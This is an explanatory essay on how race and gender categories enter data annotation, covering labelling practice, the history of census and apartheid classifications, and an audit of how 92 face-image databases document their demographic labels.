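# Race and gender in data annotation, and why their social history is left out

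## How race and gender get into a labelled dataset

Data annotation means labelling data so that a model can learn from the labels or developers can score a model against them. An annotator may write "woman" beside a photograph, mark a post "offensive", or tick the better of two chatbot answers. A fairness evaluation, which compares a system's error rates across groups of people, also needs labels because someone must first sort the people into groups, often by race and gender. These categories have a social history, since particular societies made them and used them for their own purposes, with effects on the people they sorted.

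Annotation is partly a way of classifying people, and *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it a form of social categorisation. The paper adds that most annotators live in the Global South, while many of the categories they apply come from rich Western countries.

### From a client's request to "ground truth"

Suppose a social media company wants a filter for offensive posts, and wants to know whether the filter makes more mistakes on some groups' posts than on others'. It orders labels for 10,000 posts, each shown with its author's profile picture. For every post, annotators must decide whether the text is offensive and what race and gender the author appears to be.

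Annotation jobs follow much the same course across disciplines, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who have experience of annotation. The first step is task design. The company or a contractor selects the posts and draws up a category scheme, which is a fixed list of options such as "White, Black, Asian, Indian" for race and "man, woman" for gender. Someone also writes annotation guidelines, which tell annotators how to choose.

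Small decisions at this stage change the data. One interviewee's team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualised a woman, and had to decide whether to label each sentence or each exchange. They chose the larger unit because annotators would agree more often. As a result, a remark made three times in one exchange counted once, though hearing it three times may well affect a listener more.

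The company then recruits annotators, perhaps trains them, and collects several answers per post. Its instructions convey its own values to the annotators, who, Smart and colleagues note, seldom have a way to question the labels. After a quality check, the company combines the answers for each post into one, a step called aggregation. The usual method is majority vote; *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority. The winning answer becomes the ground truth, which developers treat as correct when they train and score the filter.

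Race and gender enter this job in three places. The most obvious is the label for the person, here whoever wrote the post. The second is the label for the content, since a post may insult women or repeat an old stereotype about Black people, and an annotator who has never met the stereotype may miss it. The third is the annotators themselves, whose own race and gender come with experience that shapes what they notice. Researchers call this positionality. A company could document any one of these carefully without telling its users about the other two.

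### The race a stranger sees and the race a person states

A label is ascribed when it records how an observer classifies someone, and self-identified when it records what the person states. The company's labels for its authors are ascribed, because the annotators work only from a picture.

A woman in New York whose parents came from the Dominican Republic might answer "Dominican" when an interviewer asks her an open question about her race, but tick "Black" and "Hispanic" on a form with fixed boxes. An annotator who has only her photograph might pick "Black", and another who also sees her surname would pick "Hispanic" if the company's scheme had that option. She may also believe that most strangers take her for African American. None of these answers is a mistake. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) treats them as measurements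 of separate dimensions of race, each suited to different questions. A study of discrimination by strangers needs the race that observers see, whereas population statistics usually rely on the boxes people tick.

The race an observer records can differ widely from the race a person reports. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, an older study of US veterans' records, compared the two. Among veterans who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native, observers had recorded about 58% as White. The figure was 47% for those who called themselves Asian or Pacific Islander. For veterans who reported being White, the two records matched about 98% of the time.

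Gender can be even harder to label, because a picture may not contain the information needed to determine it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) automatically labels people in a large collection of web images. It labels only "perceived" gender, with two options, on the grounds that neither software nor people reliably identify non-binary people by sight; in an earlier dataset, human annotators used that label less than 1% of the time. Better instructions cannot fix this problem, which Harvey and colleagues would class as "impossibility", their term for cases where the data lack the information that the label requires.

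Self-identified labels may not always be the right ones. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, takes its race and colour labels from politicians' official declarations, and warns that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what a candidate declares. How others classify people also has real effects. *Socially-assigned race and health* (White, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies, most of which linked being seen as a member of a disadvantaged group with poorer health. Either kind of label can be useful, as long as the dataset's users know which kind it is.

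### What agreement measures

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same label, usually with a correction for chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of posts as harmless. If they chose labels at random in those proportions, they would still match on 82% of posts. If they actually match on 90%, their agreement covers 8 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.44. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha use the same idea. On all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

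A high agreement score shows that annotators used a label consistently, but they may all be wrong in the same way. In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate 10,710 images of faces for testing software that detects pain. Two annotators labelled the gender of the faces and agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1.00. The faces did not belong to real people, so the annotators had recovered the gender that the researchers typed into the image generator. Such labels are useful for testing whether a pain detector works equally well on faces that look female, but they are not evidence of how anyone identifies.

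Agreement between observers also varies with the racial category and perhaps with who the observers are. Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011), in *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, had observers estimate the race of 1,919 orthodontic patients from their records. The observers, almost all European American, agreed well on African and European Americans and less well on Asian, Hispanic and Native Americans. Consistency within one dataset also does not carry over to others. Khan (2021) found in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that face datasets with the same race names apply them differently.

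Several of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that agreement between annotators does not prove that labels are correct. They still sought high agreement scores because outsiders would not otherwise accept their labels as valid.

### Guidelines that impose a reading and guidelines that invite one

Whether disagreement between annotators is a fault depends on the guidelines they were given. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines from descriptive ones. Prescriptive guidelines set out one belief about, say, what counts as hateful, and annotators apply it whatever they think themselves. A company that enforces a content policy needs this kind. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like an opinion survey, which is what a researcher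 who studies how people differ needs. The paper argues that most dataset makers had chosen neither approach, so their labels were neither a proper survey nor a consistent application of a policy.

They also had 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.20. The second group received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third received only a short definition of hate speech and scored 0.15, about as low as the first group.

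Here, a brief definition had very little effect, while detailed guidelines had a large one. Detailed guidelines could teach annotators an informed reading of a word or a group. Presumably they could teach an ignorant reading just as efficiently, with an equally high kappa. But when the belief is written down, other people can read it and object.

### Five annotators and a reclaimed slur

Suppose one of the company's 10,000 posts, written by a lesbian, reads: "Every dyke I know is coming to the march on Saturday and I could cry." "Dyke" is a slur for lesbians that some lesbians have taken up for themselves, a practice linguists call reclamation. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the word remains taboo and that the Dyke Marches serve partly to take it back.

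Five annotators rate the post. Four recognise a slur and choose "offensive", but the fifth knows about the marches and chooses "not offensive". The company stores only the majority label, "offensive". In the finished dataset, this post looks the same as one that all five called offensive, and the filter will learn from both in the same way.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes majority voting as treating disagreement as noise. That is reasonable if the dissenting annotator was careless, but the guidelines may not have covered reclaimed slurs, the annotators may have been unable to tell who was writing, or they may have disagreed about who can use such words. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and majority voting doesn't provide any of them.

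How much of the dissent survives depends on what the company releases. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels of detail:

| What the company releases | What a user learns about the post |
|---|---|
| One aggregated label | It is "offensive" |
| The distribution of answers | 80% of annotators found it offensive |
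| Each annotator's answers, without names | A particular annotator dissented, and how that annotator voted elsewhere |
| Those answers plus annotators' backgrounds | The dissenter is, say, a lesbian in her thirties |

Even the fullest release would not record that she knew about the marches.

Majority voting can discard the views of individual annotators more than those of whole groups. In a dataset of judgements about whether text sounds positive or negative, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that White annotators agreed with the majority label somewhat more than Black annotators did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, and men and women did not differ significantly. In another dataset, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on labels for disgust. Voting can also hide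 a group's view that something is harmful. For most demographic groups, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) identified material that the majority rated safe and the group rated unsafe.

Dorn and colleagues offer some support for the fifth annotator's judgment. They asked six gender-queer annotators to judge posts containing slurs twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author did not. The annotators marked 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. Part of this gap follows from the instructions, which defined most kinds of harm as something only an outsider could do.

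Annotators who belong to the same community can also disagree about a label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities label posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. Agreement, measured by alpha, was no higher than 0.33 on any question, and ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 on what kind of reclamation, if any, a post showed. The sample was small and came from AI research networks, so it cannot be taken to represent the communities. Still, five lesbian annotators might well have disagreed about the march post too.

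Some cases are clearer. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote thousands of short posts to test hate speech filters, counting reclaimed slurs as non-hateful. Five trained annotators checked each post, and their agreement reached 0.93. But the researchers had written the posts to be unambiguous and avoided topics without a broad consensus, which real social media users do not do. The four filters they tested, all from that period, classified only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed-slur posts correctly.

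### What taking the history into account could mean

One modest step is to give annotators a definition together with its source. Dorn and colleagues adapted their definition of harm from work rooted in critical race theory, which studies how law and institutions sustain racism, and explained each change they made. Readers can trace and dispute a definition documented this way. It is less certain to help annotators, since a short definition achieved little in the guideline experiment.

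Guidelines could also include a note on usage and period. Chance and colleagues describe how acceptable three slurs have been in the United States over time. The b-word now appears in restaurant names and advertising, while the n-word is still taboo. The f-word was accepted in much entertainment of the early 2000s, until a public reassessment in the mid-2010s. An annotator labelling a post from 2004 needs to know whether to judge it by the standards of that year or of today. For race labels, a sentence or two might state which country's categories the scheme uses and whether annotators should guess how a person identifies or how strangers would see them. Hanna and colleagues argue more generally that annotation must rest on the social and historical context of racial classification.

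The company could also add worked examples to its guidelines, such as the march post with the label it wants and an explanation. But every addition makes the guidelines longer, and the teams that Harvey and colleagues studied already struggled to keep theirs both complete and readable.

A company could hire annotators who know the context and keep their separate answers. Dorn and colleagues recruited annotators through Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers, and agreement was fairly high. Even so, they removed 88 items that one annotator had labelled "harmful" and the other "not harmful".

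## Where the categories come from and why that might matter for labels

People who write instructions for annotating race and gender usually rely, for legal and policy reasons, on what Smart and colleagues call "state categories", the ones used on census forms, identity cards and hospital paperwork. Governments created these categories for their own purposes and have kept changing them.

### Race in the US census

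The first US census, in 1790, sorted people into free White males aged 16 and over, free White males under 16, free White females, all other free persons, and slaves. The totals decided how many seats each state got in Congress, and for that purpose a slave counted as three fifths of a person. In the same year Congress restricted naturalisation to free White persons.

Courts then had to decide who was White. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, recount two Supreme Court rulings that are hard to reconcile. In 1922 the court ruled that Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, was ineligible for citizenship because he was not Caucasian. A year later it ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, who came from Punjab, was ineligible because he was Caucasian but not White. Congress did not remove the racial restriction on citizenship until 1952.

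The categories for Black Americans changed repeatedly too. The 1870 and 1880 census forms had "mulatto" for people of mixed descent, and the 1890 form added "quadroon" and "octoroon" for people with a quarter or an eighth of Black ancestry. In 1900 only "Negro" remained. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920 and was dropped for good in 1930, when the census adopted the "one drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Negro. The census could have classified a woman with one Black grandparent as quadroon in 1890, Negro in 1900, mulatto in 1910 and Negro again in 1930.

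In 1960 the Census Bureau began asking people to state their own race, which interviewers had until then recorded by sight. Hanna and colleagues quote a sociologist who called this a "fundamental redefinition of race". In data annotation terms, the label changed from ascribed to self-identified, but the column heading stayed the same.

The racial categories in many American datasets resemble those in Directive No. 15, issued in 1977 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets statistical standards for federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), the directive listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and recorded Hispanic origin separately. Officials were to classify people of mixed descent by the category that "most closely reflects the individual's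 recognition in his community", so the choice depended on how neighbours saw the person. Corporations, schools and charities soon adopted the categories too. A 1997 revision separated Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians, let people choose more than one race, and made self-identification the preferred method, though it still allowed an observer to decide where that was more practical.

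OMB revised the directive again in March 2024. The new standards merge race and Hispanic origin into one question, add a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and ask for more detail by default. OMB made these changes largely because Hispanic and Middle Eastern respondents kept ticking "some other race". An American whose parents came from Egypt counts as White under the 1997 standards and as Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 standards. If a dataset has a "White" column but no date, its users have to guess which standards apply.

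Federal agencies originally had until March 2029 to switch to the new categories. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has moved the deadline to September 2029. In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, and went back to the 1997 categories. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) quotes former officials who saw no technical reason for this, since the bureau had been testing the new question for more than a decade.

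Then, in September 2026, the bureau proposed dropping questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, which would make it the first census since they began in 1790 to ask about neither. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Census Bureau says the count should be "colorblind" and lists race among "immaterial personal characteristics". The American Community Survey, which covers only a sample of households, could still ask. Public comment closed on 2 November with 149,928 submissions, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the plan. The bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027. As of late 2026, the country's main survey uses the 1997 standard rather than the 2024 one.

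### Race under apartheid

Under South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950, every resident had an official race, which governed where they could live, whom they could marry and which school they could attend. The act defined a White person partly by appearance and partly by whether other people generally accepted that person as White. Officials weighed the two, and people who disputed the outcome could appeal to a board. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made the system a central case in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), their book on how classifications work.

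In 1966 the authorities reclassified Sandra Laing, a ten-year-old girl with two officially White parents, as Coloured, the term for people of mixed descent. The following year, after the government changed the rules to give more weight to descent, she was officially White again. Two clerks could each have applied the rule in force at the time correctly and classified the same child differently. Both records are good evidence of what the state did to her, which a historian of apartheid would want to know, but weak evidence of her ancestry or of how she saw herself.

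### Reading race and gender from the face

The categories used to label photographs of people also have a history in the measurement of faces. Physiognomy claimed to read character and intellect from facial features, and phrenology claimed to do so from the shape of the skull. Defenders of slavery, apartheid and the Holocaust used both to make racial hierarchies look scientific, and others used them to keep women out of positions of leadership. In *Auto-essentialization*, Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) argue that software which classifies faces by gender continues this tradition. The title is their term for using automated tools to restore the belief that race and gender have a fixed essence that a machine can find in the body.

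One of the first programs to sort faces into male and female, a 1991 neural network called SexNet, misclassified 8.1% of them, while people misclassified 11.6%. A 1992 program measured sixteen facial features and relied mainly on the eyebrows and the width of the nose. It correctly classified 87.5% of new faces, in a study whose subjects were mostly White undergraduates. The paper takes these errors as a sign that faces do not divide into two kinds, but they don't establish this, because two overlapping groups that differ on average would produce similar errors. Still, people who saw only a face misjudged about one in nine, which is a high error rate for labels that will later serve as ground truth.

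The comparison with physiognomy also has limits, since a gender classifier makes no claim about anyone's intelligence. IBM's 2019 *Diversity in Faces* dataset recorded distances between points such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes, to check that a collection of faces was varied enough. Hanna and colleagues worry that someone will feed such measurements into a model that predicts personality, which would match physiognomy exactly. Without that step, physiognomy and face classification still share a narrower assumption, that the category is in the face and an observer only has to read it off.

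The paper also gives a colonial history of gender categories. British officials in nineteenth-century India sought the gradual "extinction" of the hijras, a community whose members live as neither men nor women, and used criminal law against them. In North America, boarding schools and missions imposed two genders on Indigenous peoples who had recognised more. These cases are good evidence that "man, woman" was never a universal list, but weaker evidence that the two-gender scheme began with colonial rule, and Scheuerman and colleagues mention people in Europe who fall outside it, such as the *femminielli* of Italy.

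Modern classifiers no longer require nose measurements, but they still need human annotators to mark each training image "female" or "male", often with little explanation of how they decided. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, examined how 92 image databases handled these labels.

### Sex markers on identity documents

A dataset maker who doesn't trust faces as evidence of gender might use official documents instead, but the rules for recording gender on them have been changing quickly and in opposite directions. In 2012 Argentina let people change their recorded sex by declaration, without a doctor or a judge, and a German law that does much the same took effect in November 2024. Hungary ended legal recognition of gender changes in 2020. The United States let any passport applicant choose an X in place of M or F from April 2022, but an executive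 order in January 2025 withdrew that option and tied the marker to biological sex. In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the government enforce the policy while a lawsuit against it continued.

An "F" on a passport may record the holder's sex at birth or the gender they declared, depending on the country and date of issue. India's Supreme Court recognised a third gender in 2014, so a scheme with two options has no label for people recognised as third gender under that ruling.

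### From the histories to a claim about labels

Benthall and Haynes, and Hanna and colleagues, make much the same argument from the history of race. They start with why governments made racial categories, which was to allocate rights, land and representation. Unlike height, race is something that somebody assigns to a person, based on looks, ancestry, class and the law of the day. People in another country or decade would use different criteria. A race label therefore records how a particular person was classified on one occasion, by a particular observer or on a particular form. Users who know nothing about that occasion can't tell whether two labels with the same name measure the same thing.

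Benthall and Haynes therefore recommend that every racial classification in a dataset come with a note of who made it, when, and in what circumstances.

The race labels in the best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness had no such note. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones. Hundreds of papers have cited the story. ProPublica took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which used "Black", "White", "Hispanic", "Asian" and "Native American" and marked another 343 cases "Other". Hanna and colleagues asked one of the reporters how the office assigned people to these categories, and he did not know. Some American police forces ask people their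 race, while others copy it from state records or go by appearance.

This probably doesn't undermine ProPublica's finding by itself. If deputies made mistakes at random, the gap between the groups would tend to look smaller than it was. Errors that depend on a person's criminal record would be a bigger problem. Sociologists have reported that Americans become more likely to identify as Black, or to be classified as Black by others, after time in prison, though critics attribute that result to measurement error. If the effect is real, race and arrest history in the Broward files are not independent, and nobody can say how strongly they are related without knowing how the office collected the data.

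Benthall and Haynes also make the stronger claim that "there is nothing fair about racial categories," because the categories exist to rank people. They argue that a designer who ignores race will build a system that reproduces existing inequality, but that using racial labels to correct for that inequality will reinforce the idea that race is a natural property of individuals.

### Looking for segregation in place of race

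They address this dilemma by looking for segregation and letting the groups emerge from it. They start from a cycle sociologists have described. People receive a racial category, which affects where they live and whom they know. The separated groups then get unequal chances, and the inequality makes the categories seem natural to the next generation.

The usual measure of residential segregation is the dissimilarity index:

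D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of White and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the city totals. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods and 100 residents of each race, with 80 of the White residents in one neighbourhood and 80 of the Black residents in the other. The groups' shares differ by 0.6 in each neighbourhood, so D is half of 1.2, or 0.6. D would be 0 if both groups were spread evenly and 1 if they lived entirely apart.

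The index works only if everyone already has a race label. Benthall and Haynes would replace the labels with yes-or-no features of each person, related to appearance, class and national origin. A program adds up the features of everyone in a neighbourhood and rescales the totals so that neighbourhoods are comparable. It then uses principal component analysis to find the combination of features on which the neighbourhoods differ most. Each resident gets a score on that combination, and a cut-off divides the residents into two groups. A fairness evaluation can compare error rates between these groups even though nobody has been labelled "Black" or "White".

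A second version uses social networks. The program adds up the features of each pair of connected people, finds the main dimension of difference among the pairs, and again divides people into groups. The assortativity coefficient, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa, then measures how separate the groups are. For example, if two groups have equal shares of the connections, chance alone would keep 50% of connections within a group. If 80% stay within a group, the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

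Such groups are appealing because they would follow local conditions, so nobody would be applying American categories to Brazil, and because they could reveal kinds of discrimination that census categories miss. But Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system when they proposed it, and there are good reasons to doubt that it could replace race labels. Neighbourhoods might differ most in income or in their share of students. To find out whether the groups correspond to race, a researcher would have to collect the racial labels that the method was meant to avoid. And if the features for appearance came from photographs, an annotator or a classifier would have to label the photographs first.

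Hanna and colleagues agree with the criticism but reject the proposed solution. A landlord who turns away Black applicants goes by race as Americans ordinarily understand it, so a substitute category may miss the applicants he turned away. Groups derived from housing patterns may also mean little in a courtroom or a workplace. Hanna and colleagues also expect people to treat any race-like group as a race, as customers of genetic ancestry tests have done despite geneticists' warnings. The method looks more useful as a supplement to the official list, for finding divisions the list leaves out.

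### Western categories and annotators elsewhere

In much commercial annotation, unlike in the cases so far, the person who assigns the label has not lived in the society that made the category. Psychology long drew conclusions about all of humanity from experiments on people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. Annotation partly reverses this, because workers in poorer countries judge photographs and posts that come largely from rich ones. Smart and colleagues call the possible result an "inverse WEIRD" effect.

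Benthall and Haynes point out that a Latin American of European descent may become Hispanic only after moving to the United States. An annotator in Nairobi who has to pick out Hispanic faces must apply a distinction that American officials drew and few people around her use. She can learn it from the guidelines, or she can guess what the client wants, which Smart and colleagues say annotators under economic pressure often do. Because the industry treats annotators as interchangeable, her answer counts the same in the dataset as one from someone in Los Angeles.

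Smart and colleagues also fear that the imposed categories will change the world they describe. In an example they borrow from the political scientist James Scott, a timber company maps a forest by the wood it can sell, then uses its power to make the forest fit the map. A platform that recognised only two genders could likewise push its users to present themselves as one or the other.

Their work is theoretical and does not compare labels from different countries, so it cannot show how large the inverse effect is. Using a foreign category is also not always a mistake. A company that wants to know whether its filter treats Hispanic Americans fairly needs the American category, wherever the annotators live. But an annotator in Nairobi may be a poor judge of whom Americans would take for Hispanic. Researchers could test this version of the complaint about imposed categories.

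### What the objections leave standing

A label is valid if it measures what its users need to measure, and categories with an ugly past can do that well. Francis Galton, who developed the statistical idea of correlation, was a eugenicist who ranked Africans far below Europeans, but that does not make correlation less useful. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways of measuring race in the United States, in which a plain five-category question about self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the alternatives did. This is unsurprising given the history they describe, in which American institutions used roughly these categories to decide who got what.

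History still matters because it supplies the definition. An annotator deciding whether an Egyptian American is White needs to know which year's standard applies, and so does anyone who later uses the label. The annotator doesn't need to know about the Naturalization Act of 1790. That older history is relevant to whether the project needs race labels at all and what it would use them for, which the project should decide before hiring her.

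Labels assigned by an observer can also be appropriate, since a study of discrimination needs the race that others see. Hanna and colleagues are specific about which observer's judgment is relevant. For racial profiling in the street, it is one made at first sight. For discrimination in hiring or housing, it is often one made after hearing an accent or reading a surname, and an annotator with only a photograph cannot reproduce it. Some audits of face software avoid the problem by sorting faces by skin tone, which is more relevant to how a camera performs than to how a landlord discriminates. Defending observer-assigned labels therefore requires knowing who the observers were and what information they had, which strengthens the case for documentation.

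The weakest claim is that using racial categories, even to correct unfairness, does harm by reinforcing them. Benthall and Haynes present it as theory and do not measure the effect. The harm of having no categories is easier to see. COMPAS did not take race as an input, and ProPublica could find the racial gap in its errors only because a sheriff's office had recorded race. The dispute over a plan that could remove race questions from the 2030 census raises the same problem. In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional staff director for census oversight, says the American Community Survey's race data are not detailed enough to enforce fair housing and voting laws. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, makes a similar case against the plan.

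The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, has called the 2024 standards "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race". Its politics are far from those of Benthall and Haynes, but it too holds that official categories sustain racial division. Unlike the Center, Benthall and Haynes argue that a system blind to race will continue to reproduce racial inequality, and they looked for another way to detect that inequality. Until such a method works, auditors need the ordinary categories.

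Much of this literature is about the United States. Benthall and Haynes choose African Americans as their central case, and most of the history in Hanna and colleagues is that of the US census. Evidence from elsewhere supports the general claim that categories vary by place, including evidence from apartheid South Africa and a study in which Hungarians of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were poor. But if categories vary by place, the American history is less useful elsewhere. A team labelling posts in India would learn from it to ask who made the local categories and what they are now used to decide, but to write its guidelines it would need the history of caste and religion in India, which these papers do not provide.

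## What face-image datasets say about their race and gender labels

Developers build face recognition software from large collections of photographs, and most of the people who assemble these collections publish a paper or website describing them. In 2020, Scheuerman and colleagues read this documentation for 92 image databases to find out how often the makers explained where their race and gender categories came from and how people were assigned to them.

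### From 277 papers to 92 databases

To find databases that other researchers were using, the team searched the digital libraries of the ACM and the IEEE, two of the largest associations in computing, for terms such as "facial recognition". They downloaded 22,661 papers in December 2019. After removing duplicates, they kept the 277 papers that were published between 2014 and 2019 and whose authors had listed face recognition or face classification as a keyword.

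Those papers mentioned 160 databases. The team excluded videos, 3D models and other media, collections without people, and two databases they could find no documentation for. They usually treated successive versions of a database as one, and ended up with 92.

Their codebook listed four things to record about each database. The first two were whether the documentation mentioned race or gender, and whether every image had its own label or the makers gave only totals, such as "56% female and 44% male". The other two were whether the makers gave a source for their categories and, where images had labels, whether they explained how they had assigned them. Ethnicity and skin colour counted as race, and sex counted as gender.

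### How many makers explained their labels

Of the 92 databases, 33 had gender labels for individual images, and 15 of those also had race labels. Another 25 had only totals, and the remaining 34 had no information about race or gender.

| What the makers published | Race labels (15 databases) | Gender labels (33 databases) |
|---|---|---|
| A source for the categories | 3 | 2 |
| Some account of the labelling | 6 | 4 |
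| Neither | 9 | 29 |

Every database with a source also had an account of the labelling, so the first two rows overlap.

The 34 databases with no demographic information may not have needed it, since a program that checks whether two photographs show the same person needs only a name or number for each face. But other researchers often add labels later, as they did with gender labels for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection originally released without them.

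Somebody must have classified the people in the 25 databases with totals in order to count them. VGGFace2's makers named an online knowledge base as their source. For the other 24, Scheuerman and colleagues could only assume that the makers had either asked people or judged them by eye. Users of these databases therefore can't tell whether the totals describe self-identified or ascribed race and gender.

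A database counted as having a source for its categories if it cited something that supported them or if its makers claimed relevant expertise. Only three of the 15 databases met this lenient test for race, and two of those recorded skin colour instead of racial groups. The third, 10K US Adult Faces, had seven options, including "Hispanic", "Middle Eastern" and "other". Its makers took the options from a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and compared the results with the 1990 US census, whose categories did not match. The makers of some databases used census categories, but none discussed what governments had used them for.

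The categories varied widely for race but hardly at all for gender. One database, from Radboud University, had two racial options, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". Nearly every database had two options for gender, though 5% of the faces in one were reported as still "unsure".

### Mugshots with more than one race

MORPH-II, a collection of 55,134 American police mugshots from 2003 to 2007, has been a standard benchmark for software that estimates age. Police had arrested most of the 13,617 people in it more than once, and for 33 of them the recorded race changed between arrests. A 2017 report by two researchers who were cleaning up the 2008 release describes how a team settled these cases. Scheuerman and colleagues quote this account but misattribute it to MORPH's makers.

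*Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (Yip, Bingham and colleagues, 2018) describes the cleaning in more detail. The team first read research on classifying race and drew up guidelines for perceiving it, on the basis that eyes and noses are informative and skin tone is not. They practised on MORPH images whose labels they took to be correct. If most of a person's mugshots were labelled with the same race, they applied that label to the rest, so a man recorded as White 24 times and Black once was labelled White in every image. Where there was no clear majority, they judged by looking at the images. If they still couldn't decide, they chose "Other", as they did for a woman whom police had recorded as Asian, White and Black.

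The procedure is clear, and the team also marked each changed image with a code for the reason. But it assumes that each person has one correct race and that the other records are errors. According to Yip and colleagues, most mugshot data are self-reported. Some of the 33 people may have given different answers at different arrests, or different officers may have judged their race differently.

The account also covers only about one person in 400. Everyone else's race label comes from police records, and the documentation doesn't describe how the police obtained it. MORPH still counts as one of the six databases with some account of how race was labelled, so even an account this limited was enough to qualify.

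### Three workers and the label "attractive woman"

Mechanical Turk workers were paid to label the faces in PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. Three workers saw each image, and only labels on which all three agreed were kept. This process produced more than 125,000 labels in a month.

Scheuerman and colleagues found two gendered labels in PubFig, "male" and "attractive woman", but no "female" or "attractive man". Presumably a face without the "male" label was meant to be a woman's. Workers needed a standard to decide whether a woman was attractive, and the dataset's makers did not explain whose standard that was.

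Requiring three matching answers removes careless mistakes, but it also removes faces that careful annotators label differently. The labels left for training and testing software cover only the easy cases. The same rule would have excluded most of the people the MORPH team found hard to classify.

### The two databases that documented both

Only two databases gave a source for both their race and gender labels and explained how the labelling was done. The first, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains photographs of members of parliament. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made it for *Gender Shades*, their 2018 study showing that commercial gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women. They considered racial labels too unstable, so they recorded skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. Three annotators, including the authors,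 labelled each person, and a dermatologist then decided the final skin type.

Gender Shades labelled each politician's gender using their name, a title such as "Ms" and their photograph. It used only "male" and "female" because the software being tested gave only those two answers, and it acknowledged that this left people out. The choice was practical and sound for testing such software, but it also meant that the benchmark took its categories from the products it was built to criticise.

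The second database, IBM's *Diversity in Faces*, contains almost a million photographs from Flickr. Its makers recorded skin colour as well as the facial distances mentioned earlier, and cited a published method for each measure. A program gave every face a gender score between 0 and 1, which they hoped would be less rigid than two categories. Crowdworkers also labelled each face, but on a scale of male versus female. A score of 0.5 from the program means that the face was hard to classify as male or female, and isn't evidence that the person is non-binary.

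IBM's team also wrote that gender can mean biological sex, psychological identity or a social role, and that an incomplete scheme could lead to unfair software. They still gave the crowdworkers two categories. Such documentation lets critics see what the makers did, but it doesn't make the labels more valid. Both databases also replaced racial categories with physical traits, so their makers did not have to explain where any list of races came from.

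### Care for lighting and care for race

Scheuerman and colleagues contrast these thin explanations with what the same makers wrote about photography, which often covered lighting, image quality and camera angle at length. The makers of one Carnegie Mellon University database named it after pose, illumination and expression, the three things they varied. They recorded each subject's sex, but wrote that they had not yet decided whether to include race.

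The comparison is informative but not entirely fair. As the team point out, angles have agreed units and race does not. People who build a database to study lighting will also naturally describe the lighting. The team did not count how many databases came with detailed notes on photography, so the contrast rests on their impression from reading.

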